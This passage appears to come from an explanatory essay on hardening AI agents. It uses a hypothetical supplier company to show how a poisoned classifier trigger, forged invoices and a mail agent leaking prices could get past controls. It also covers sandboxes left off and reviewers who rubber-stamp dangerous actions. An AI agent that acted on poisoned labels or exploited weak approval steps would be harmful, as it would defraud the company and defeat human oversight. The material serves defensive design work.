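In the hardened design, the planner may still accept the label and ask for the payment. The payment service refuses because the account doesn't match the register. An employee phones the real supplier and learns that the invoice is forged. The company loses some staff time, and the log gives it a reason to examine the classifier.

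Some harm remains possible in the hardened design. A dishonest registered supplier could use the trigger to bill for goods it has not delivered. Its account and order would match, so it could collect up to $5,000 a day without a signature until it had used up its open orders. The classifier could also label a confidential contract "trusted", in which case the harness would not block outgoing mail. The mail agent could then send one supplier's prices to another registered supplier. Someone who works for the company or deceives its staff by phone could also defeat the account check.

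### The price of strict limits

The available evidence suggests that strict limits make agents slower and less independent. Matsuoka cites an evaluation of CaMeL, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and enforces rules on where the data may go. CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in place. Some of the other 33 percent might have failed without the restrictions too, so the restrictions may not account for the whole shortfall.

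People may also leave a good control switched off. The AgentWorm paper found 82 readable public configurations of OpenClaw, and none had enabled the sandbox that stopped the attack in its tests. The sandbox is off by default, so these users may never have considered it. The Forum reports a similar difficulty with permissions that an agent receives for one task and loses afterwards. They reduce risk but are awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

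The supplier company can reduce the time its staff spend on approvals by requiring them only for a few consequential actions and leaving the rest of the work to its agents. Suppose 2,000 of its daily documents lead to payments, and 5 percent of those exceed the limit or involve a changed account. At five minutes each, the 100 approvals would take about eight hours, or one person's working day. If the company lowered the limit until half of the payments needed approval, the work would take 83 hours and about ten people.

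Human reviewers may also approve requests without much scrutiny. The Forum raises as an open question whether confirmations that users passively click through create only an illusion of oversight. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers stopped only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. If the company's reviewers caught forged invoices at the same rate, they would approve about 86 of every 100 that reached them.

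The company can make careless approval harder by having the approver type an account number obtained from the supplier by phone, instead of pressing a button beside the word "trusted". The payment service can then compare the typed number with the one on the invoice. No study cited here has tested this procedure against a poisoned classifier, but the comparison doesn't depend on the approver noticing anything odd about the invoice.
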